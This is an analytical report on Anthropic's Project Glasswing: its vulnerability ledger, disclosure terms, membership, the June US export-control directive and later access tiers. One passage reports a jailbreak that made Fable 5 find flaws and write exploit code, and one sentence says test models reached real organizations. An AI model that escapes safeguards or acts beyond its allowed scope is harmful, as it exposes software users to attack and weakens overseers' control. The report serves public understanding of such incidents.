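In two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, which is strong evidence that the problem it described in May had grown worse. By then, most of the early reports were well past the 90-day period, so that period no longer convincingly explained the shortage of patches.

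In November, the 217 findings marked as fixed were about 3% of the 7,349 that Anthropic had listed individually, down from about 7% in September. That share is very low, although many of the newer reports had arrived only recently. The fixes were about 0.6% of all findings, but that percentage is misleading because the total includes flaws that maintainers had not heard about and so could not fix. In September, most of the listed findings were flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

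The ledger probably also misses some fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic with the discovery, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Maintainers usually publish a CVE once they have a patch. Some of the 442 may come from Anthropic's work with other models or outside this scan, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In May, Anthropic warned that it was probably undercounting patches, because it has to search for those that maintainers do not announce.

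VulnCheck was also suspicious of the share of checked findings that Anthropic counts as real, which had risen from 90.8% to 94.2% despite the duplicates and withdrawals. A duplicate can be a real flaw, so counting it as one is not an error, but a maintainer gains nothing from reading a second report of the same flaw.

Attackers had used just two of the 442 catalogued flaws, according to VulnCheck. On its own, that number could mean either that most of the flaws were too minor to be worth an attacker's time or that maintainers fixed them before attackers noticed, which was Glasswing's purpose.

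KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the fix does not appear there. Some coverage nevertheless treated the ledger as the record of the whole project. The summary that appeared with *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) stated that Glasswing had resulted in only 217 fixes. That figure is too low, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 bugs that it had found with Mythos Preview in a single version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks reported another 75 repaired issues in May, most of them found with AI.

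## What could members tell others about what they found?

Until mid-May 2026, members of Project Glasswing could tell outsiders little about what they had found with Claude Mythos Preview, because their agreements with Anthropic contained confidentiality terms. Anthropic then loosened the terms to let members say that they belonged to the project and share their findings with other companies, regulators and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure.

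### The first agreements

Two accounts of the original terms appeared on May 18. According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had made Mythos Preview users sign confidentiality agreements to stop findings from spreading. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and that partners had asked for confidentiality themselves, Babu (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*.

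These accounts are closer than they look, because Anthropic acknowledged that the agreements members signed to get the model included confidentiality protections. A clause in a contract is as binding as a separate document, so Anthropic was denying only that members had made the promise in a separate document. Its statement that the partners had wanted the protections is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own account.

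According to Babu, partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they were afraid that attackers would target them. Both concerns make sense, because a list of unpatched flaws in a bank's systems would be very useful to a thief, and a company known to have Mythos Preview might attract people who wanted the model or the exploits it had written.

But these are mainly reasons for Anthropic and the other members to keep quiet about a company's flaws. They don't explain why that company should be unable to warn others about a flaw it was willing to reveal. The clause is not public, so it is unclear how much the first agreements restricted. The agreements evidently did not keep every membership secret, since the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley told analysts in April that their banks had the model.

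### A flaw in a shared library

Suppose a member bank uses Mythos Preview to check its mobile app and finds a serious flaw in an open-source library, ready-made code that many programs include. A small credit union outside Glasswing uses the same library. The bank's discovery can protect the credit union only if someone warns it or the library's maintainers release a patch.

| Whom the bank could tell | Before the change | After the change |
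|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Other members | Yes, as far as the bank was able | Yes |
| The library's maintainers | Probably, perhaps through Anthropic | Yes, directly |
| The credit union | Apparently not | Yes, privately at first |
| Regulators and industry bodies | Apparently not, unless the law required it | Yes |
| The press and the public | Apparently not | Yes, normally after a patch or a deadline |

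The "before" column is partly a reconstruction. Anthropic had planned from the start for members to share information with each other, and wrote in June that they had done so within the first weeks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes an earlier arrangement in which findings went to Anthropic but not to defenders outside the program.

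The rules on what members could tell maintainers are the hardest to reconstruct. Nobody can fix an open-source library properly without its maintainers, so members must have had some way to reach them. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* pointed out that Anthropic could have become a bottleneck if every report had to go through it. The company already had a backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws from its own open-source scan.

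After the change, the bank could warn the credit union but did not have to. It might stay silent because its lawyers were nervous or because it did not know who else used the library.

### Gottheimer's letter and the May revision

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to object to the terms. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), a press release from his office, includes the full text of the letter. Gottheimer wrote that, as he understood it, members had signed an NDA that prevented "any information sharing with other organizations" about critical vulnerabilities they found. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement.

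Gottheimer argued that many organizations run the same software, but most will never have Mythos Preview or could not afford to use it much. A discovery in one member's systems can therefore protect many others if the member is free to share it. He gave the example of a large utility or hospital that wants to warn smaller ones in its industry. He accepted that there should be some vetting of who receives such warnings. He also asked OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its Trusted Access for Cyber program.

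The argument is strongest when the recipients of a warning can act on it. A small hospital usually can't repair a flawed software library, but it may be able to turn off the affected feature, block suspicious traffic or watch its logs for signs of an attack. However, each extra recipient makes it more likely that the details will leak before a patch exists. Sharing methods is less risky, because a member can explain how it organized its search without revealing any flaws.

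Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but the dates make this doubtful. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* dates the letter to a Monday, probably May 18, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. His office may have raised the matter privately before then, and the letter may have encouraged Anthropic to announce the change. Anthropic also faced commercial pressure. Gizmodo noted that in the week Anthropic began telling partners, OpenAI announced Daybreak, a security program that let anyone request a scan of their code through a form.

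Under the revised terms, members could generally disclose that they were in Glasswing. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code from the project at their own discretion. Babu listed the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. This went further than Gottheimer's request, which covered trusted organizations and government agencies. Anthropic kept one condition, that members follow responsible disclosure norms.

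### Why some secrecy is still necessary

If the bank published the library flaw on the day it found it, attackers could use it against the credit union and every other user of the library before a patch was available. Even the library's name is worth hiding, because an attacker who knows it can use an AI model to search its code for the flaw.

The usual 90-day deadline exists because maintainers might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely, but it can also hurt users. In 2015, Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software when the 90 days ran out, before Microsoft had released a patch, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, as Tech Brew recalled.

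Keeping a flaw's details secret protects users less once a patch is out, because AI can quickly turn a known flaw into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, and the model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. For each of these, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Waiting 45 days after a patch to publish the technical details still helps against less capable attackers, but does little against someone with a similar model.

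Keeping a flaw secret for a long time before it is patched is also risky, because other people may find it. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. Attackers could have found those flaws too.

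Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's disclosure targets to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic aims to publish sooner if a patch comes out earlier, though it will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after the patch. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can get extensions.

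These rules cover flaws that Anthropic finds, not those that members find in their own software. They will put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Unless patching speeds up, shorter deadlines could lead Anthropic to publish more flaws before anyone has fixed them.

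### How a hash proves prior knowledge

Anthropic produced the hashes it published in April with SHA-3-224, a hash function that turns a document of any length into a string of 224 bits, which Anthropic writes as 56 characters. Changing even one letter of the document produces a completely different string.

The method works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document *m* that describes a flaw.
2. It computes the hash *h* = H(*m*), where H is the hash function, and publishes only *h*.
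3. After the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes *m*.
4. Anyone can compute H(*m*) and check that the result equals *h*.

It is practically impossible to work backward from the hash *h* to the document *m*, so publishing *h* does not reveal the flaw. It is also practically impossible to find a second document with the same hash, so Anthropic cannot publish *h* now and write a more impressive *m* later.

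But the document has to be hard to guess. If it contained only a program's name, an attacker could hash thousands of popular program names and look for a match. The documents behind Anthropic's ledger are much longer. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each contains the flaw's location, a description, technical details and the steps to reproduce it, in a strict format with no extra spaces. The format matters because a single added space would change the hash.

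Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hidden files could be empty. Outsiders can therefore judge a flaw only after Anthropic reveals the file and they can test the flaw themselves.

On timing, the hash proves only that Anthropic had the document by the time outsiders could see the hash. Each ledger entry also has a commitment date, but Anthropic takes this from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed or first published the hash.

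One of the April hashes shows how a check would work. Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines. It let a customer's machine write to the host's memory, although the program was written in a language meant to prevent such errors. Anthropic's ledger now names a flaw in Firecracker, AWS's open-source virtual machine software, that closely fits the description and is probably the same one. Because the ledger uses a longer hash and a different document format, Anthropic would have to release the original April document to confirm this.

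Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, the documents for anything it had reported by launch day were due by August 20. In mid-July, the April post still showed the hashes without the documents. It is unclear whether Anthropic met the deadline.

Anthropic reveals its ledger entries in stages. It publishes only the hash and the commitment date before it tells the maintainers, and adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery after it sends the report. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, and outsiders can then check its claims. Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that high.

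### Did Anthropic report within 90 days?

Anthropic published its first update on May 22, 45 days before its July 6 deadline. The update covered what Anthropic had learned, some of the flaws that maintainers had fixed and the tools it was making available, so on a literal reading Anthropic kept its promise.

The update included few details about members' own results, however. Anthropic said that details could endanger users who had not yet installed patches. It promised "much more detail about what we've learned" once patches were widely in place, but did not set a date.

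That explanation justifies withholding details of unpatched flaws, but not the number of flaws that members had fixed, which would not help an attacker. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". On the same day, June 8, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to treat July 6 as a checkpoint and reassess Anthropic's claims when the report came out, so at least one critic did not regard the May update as the promised report.

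Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller report by July 6 or since. In November, its launch page had only two dated entries, the original announcement and the October change to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's post *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) looked back on Glasswing but gave no new count of what members had found or fixed.

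The most detailed disclosures since May concern Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects on May 22. By November 2 it showed 5,087 in 680 projects. Three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws, had fallen since October because Anthropic found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

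The dashboard and the ledger give different counts of patched flaws. The dashboard's count of 629 is nearly three times the 217 that VulnCheck found marked as fixed in the ledger a week later. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger without reviewing it enough.

Anthropic also does not appear to have published the practical recommendations it had planned to write with leading security organizations. In the May update, it advised developers to release patches faster and make updates easier to install. It told companies to test and install patches sooner, require more than a password to log in and keep thorough logs. It acknowledged that this advice was "not new". In June it said it was still working on best practices for reporting flaws to open-source maintainers.

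Work on a shared system for handling reports made more progress. On June 25, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, AWS, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Akrites gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and one standard process for disclosing flaws. If it works as intended, a bank that finds a flaw in a shared library will be able to report it through the same channel as Anthropic.

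## Who was let in later, and who decided?

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations in April 2026 to about 200 in June. Anthropic picked the new members, but the US government gained influence over who could use the models. In April, the White House objected to a planned expansion. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was approving a list of organizations by name.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Organizations with access | The US government's part |
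|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Launch | About 50 | Anthropic briefed officials beforehand |
| Late April | Anthropic proposes about 70 more | Would have been about 120 | The White House objects |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 | About 200, once all pass security checks | Several weeks of talks with Anthropic |
| June 12 | Anthropic disables Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None, for these two models | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both |
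| June 26 | Mythos 5 starts to return | More than 100, all American | Commerce approves a list |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Other members still waiting for Mythos 5 | Commerce keeps the right to reimpose them |

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon while other parts of the government were asking for its model. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. This required the military to stop using Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in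 government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The ban had large gaps. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts while the case continued, but could do business with the rest of the government. The Pentagon itself still had Claude in some highly sensitive systems, under older terms of service and without the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*.

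Mythos Preview made the ban harder to maintain. In April, agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use the model, and the office said it was looking into it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Bessent met Amodei the same month, and officials began drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. One of Axios' sources called this a way to "save face and bring em back in". But another administration official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in the government.

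### Which US agencies had the model

The best-documented government user is the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US military and intelligence networks. On April 19, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview (*Axios' Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The agency is part of the Defense Department, whose leaders called Anthropic a security risk.

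| Agency | Reported access in April | Through Glasswing? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Used Mythos Preview | Yes, according to press reports |
| Other parts of the Defense Department | Some use, according to Axios' sources | Unclear |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Tested the model | Probably not, since it evaluates AI models for the government |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None as of April 21 | No |

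Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report of wider use in the Defense Department. The department's other offices probably did not get the newest model through their existing contracts, because those contracts did not give them the latest updates.

CISA's absence is odd because the agency helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, which is close to Glasswing's purpose, and Anthropic had briefed it on the model. The administration had been reducing CISA's capacity for a year, and Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) raised the possibility that turmoil at the agency had kept it from moving faster to get access.

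Anthropic's announcements do not name any US agency as a member. The claim that the NSA belonged to Glasswing comes from reports such as eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*, which counted it among the 40 or so additional organizations and said it was scanning its own systems for flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were also helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Anthropic's published terms allowed only defensive work, which would cover the scanning. If the reports about cyber operations are right, the NSA must have had different terms for them, whether or not it was a Glasswing member.

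### The White House objection in April

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies and organizations. The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg that night (*Lowenkron and Anderson, Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Some accounts, such as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), referred to an expansion to 120 companies, which was roughly the proposed total including the original members.

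White House officials gave two reasons for opposing the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They said that more users meant more chances for misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use. A small group of unauthorized users had also gained access to the model around the launch, which The Next Web said made officials more anxious about any expansion.

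White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

Anthropic rejected this argument. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson told Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more organizations. Within six weeks, Anthropic had announced an expansion twice as large and released Fable 5 to the public, which supports its claim but doesn't prove that it had the capacity in April. More computers may have come online by June, and the new models' lower prices suggest that they cost less to run than Mythos Preview.

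The objection had no apparent legal force. Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan, but the reports mention no order, license requirement or law that the expansion would break. The Decoder's headline said that the White House "blocks" wider access, which made the objection sound more formal than it was. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the department's later use of export controls on AI models as unprecedented, so no such control was in place in April.

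Anthropic still had good reasons to listen to the government. It was trying to get the supply chain designation lifted, federal agencies were potential customers, and the government could look for a legal power to use if the company ignored it. OpenAI also deferred to an informal request in June, initially releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

### The June expansion

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organizations. Five weeks earlier, the White House had opposed its proposal to add 70. Anthropic wrote that the decision followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with the government, existing members, the security industry and open-source maintainers. It did not mention the objection, explain what had changed or say whether the 150 included the 70 organizations it had proposed in April.

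The new members were based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries with little representation in the original group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Others were what Anthropic called vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organizations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so the 150 did not all receive the model on June 2. Anthropic did not publish the requirements, but they presumably covered how well an organization could protect the model and any exploits it produced, since one careless member could expose both.

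Anthropic was more open about its criteria than it had been in April. It wrote that a successful attack on any of the new members' code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Few national utilities would pass that test if only their own customers counted. Belgium has about 12 million people and Germany about 84 million, so even an attack that cut off every customer of a German power company would directly affect fewer than 100 million. A company that makes control software for power plants in thirty countries could pass easily. The threshold favors suppliers over the organizations that use their products, unless Anthropic also counted indirect effects, such as a blackout that spreads across borders. Anthropic did not explain how it made its estimates or what it meant by "affect". It applied the figure only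 to most of the new members, so a hospital group or a water company that serves far fewer people could still be admitted.

Anthropic expected demand to far exceed this expansion. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools available. In later rounds of Glasswing, it planned to prioritize adding more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, in the US and abroad.

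CyberScoop reported that Trump signed an executive order on AI security hours after the announcement. The order set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach behind the order since about the third week of April, before the White House objected to the 70 organizations.

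### NATO, ENISA and India

Anthropic did not name any of the 150, so most of what outsiders know about foreign members comes from the press.

| Organization | What reporters were told | What was confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | It was in the June expansion, according to the Financial Times | Not in Anthropic's announcement |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic had invited it to join | An ENISA official said it did not yet have access |
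| Indian organizations | Fewer than ten, from government and business | None identified by Anthropic or by themselves |

ENISA came close to joining. Anthropic met the European Commission, the EU's executive, in San Francisco on May 29 and said that weekend that the agency could have access. ENISA would have been the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the EU first had to set up a secure way for the agency to use it, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained. Before it could do so, the US government intervened and Anthropic withdrew the invitation. Chatham House wrote that the EU lost its access, but ENISA had probably not yet received any.

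In the weeks before the expansion, India's government and its software industry association both held meetings to seek access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that they had succeeded, but could not identify which organizations received access.

The newspaper also listed 13 other countries with new members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India and the United States bring the total to 15, but Anthropic said there were more than 15, so at least one is missing. Britain is an obvious candidate. Its AI Security Institute had already tested the model, but as an outside evaluator.

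### The export-control directive of June 12

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

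The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's claim that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously.

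Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate and called the jailbreak narrow, saying it unlocked only routine defensive work. In *Anthropic's Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. These results weaken the case for treating the jailbreak as an emergency, although they come from the company whose product was at issue. They also don't rule out a more serious jailbreak, which Anthropic expected someone to find eventually.

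The jailbreak was also a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from Glasswing members. They had passed Anthropic's vetting and had a version with fewer safeguards, so they did not need a jailbreak to make it look for vulnerabilities. The government may have been worried about something else, such as foreign intelligence services getting access to Mythos 5 through a member. Its letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

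### The legal basis

Lutnick's directive was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer there, the law can treat this as an export to France, known as a deemed export.

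Mayer Brown identified the two powers that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a license when something poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the model's reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for turning that concern into a license requirement for every foreigner in the world.

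Mayer Brown also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on a computer run by Anthropic or a cloud company. Commerce had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give Commerce the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce did not already have it.

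By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The directive placed a legal duty on Anthropic and gave its customers an order to challenge in court, which opponents of the White House's April objection had not had.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. According to Kahn, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had described its product as a weapon for so long that a government was bound to believe it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

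### Who lost access, and who got it back first

Glasswing members that already had access to Mythos 5 lost it after three days and could not start getting it back until June 26. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the NSA also lost access, even though the White House had wanted to protect the agency's access in April.

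At least some members could keep using the older model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment from hackers, confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

It is less clear whether foreign members kept Mythos Preview. The Next Web saw a pattern in two American companies keeping access while ENISA lost its invitation. But ENISA had not yet started using the model, so its case doesn't show what happened to foreign members that were already using it. The loss of its invitation is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that other models were unaffected. Anthropic may have interpreted the order cautiously or planned to give ENISA one of the newer models instead.

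Foreign organizations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the license requirement for "trusted partners" listed in an annex. Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions, and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that some were government agencies. All the organizations on it were American. The government did not publish the list, and it is unclear who proposed the names. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

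The letter treated people differently from organizations. A French engineer working for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, as could Anthropic's foreign staff, but a French company could not, even if everyone using the model there was an American citizen. Glasswing membership was no longer enough for access, since American members that were not on the list also had to wait.

Members outside the approved group still had to wait for Mythos 5 after Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other "domestic and international partners". A note added on July 1 said access to both models had been restored, but did not mention foreign members separately. Chatham House described the talks about international partners as still under way on July 2. Anthropic does not appear to have announced when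 the last of these members got the model.

### The price of lifting the controls

The government dropped the license requirement but kept much of its influence. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

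Anthropic also trained a new safeguard classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so they could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

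To avoid another dispute over how serious a jailbreak was, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could already do the same work. The company and the government could still disagree about the scores, but they would be using the same criteria.

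Chatham House argued that the sudden changes in policy made it harder for allies to cooperate on AI risks, and that excluding foreign defenders and safety institutes would leave the US less prepared for a cross-border crisis. Anthropic still planned to add more members abroad to Glasswing. The US government also continued to help decide who could have the most capable models, including by helping to review applications for Specialized Access, the tier to which Anthropic assigned Glasswing members in October.

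## What are the access terms now?

In April 2026, only companies that Anthropic picked could use Claude Mythos Preview. By December, an individual researcher with a paid Claude subscription could apply for the latest Mythos model, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. Anthropic had already loosened access in August, when it began giving more customers the model's findings but not the model, and again in October, when it folded Project Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), an application scheme with three tiers.

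### August: the findings without the model

On August 21, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its product for scanning companies' code. The product had used the public model Opus 4.7 in the spring. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that it was in public beta for customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations. Customers choose which of their own code to scan and get a list of suspected flaws, each with the type of weakness, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix that a person must approve before it is used. Anthropic charges for scans as ordinary token use, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

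Glasswing members could type requests to the model directly. If it found a flaw in a company's login page, a member could ask for a working exploit, then ask the model to combine that flaw with another. A Claude Security customer learns which line of code is faulty and how to repair it, but cannot ask for the exploit. Anthropic argued that direct, unrestricted access is the riskiest way to offer a model, and that the risk falls sharply when users receive only a specific defensive output, such as a patch or an alert.

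The argument is sound but incomplete, because findings can also help attackers. A report that names the faulty line saves an attacker much of the work, and a weaker public model may be able to do the rest. In the Amazon case in June, all eight models that Anthropic tested could write the demonstration exploit. Anthropic describes the product as a scanner for code the customer owns, but anyone can download open-source code and present it as their own project.

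TNW saw a further reason for caution in Anthropic's July disclosure that its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured security tests. But those models were acting for Anthropic's own testers, so the incidents support limiting what a model can connect to more than they support limiting what customers can ask.

In August the scanning was already available, but Anthropic was still planning to have security companies build Mythos 5 into the tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already use to detect and respond to attacks. The model would run in the background, and the user would see only a defined result, such as a list of suggested patches.

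The third August change was the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in usage credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects. Grants can pay for patching known flaws, scanning and patching processes that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Anthropic said it would start with a few larger grants.

The fund is almost nine times the $4 million in cash that Anthropic gave in April, but TNW objected that credits help only projects that already have people to run the model. European Union rules on reporting exploited vulnerabilities, which took effect on September 11, were also about to create more work for organizations that look after open-source projects.

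### October: an application scheme

In June, Anthropic wrote that the CVP would eventually give many more organizations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. Until October, the CVP covered only weaker models. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it as a free program that reduced interruptions for professionals using Opus and Sonnet. A penetration tester could therefore apply for looser safeguards on those models, but not for access to Mythos. Glasswing offered that access, but most organizations had no way to apply.

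Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on October 6, 2026, combined the two. It explained that conservative safeguards on the company's public models block most cybersecurity work. Anyone can still use the models to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts, but they may refuse to take apart malware or confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

Anthropic released new figures for Glasswing at the same time. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's open-source scan had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical, roughly three times the 10,000 that Anthropic reported in May. The members' figures came from a survey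 of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to assess without knowing how many partners answered and how typical they were. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that, despite Glasswing, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and started a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. The program provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to people who protect the equipment that runs power grids, water systems and transport networks.

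### The three tiers

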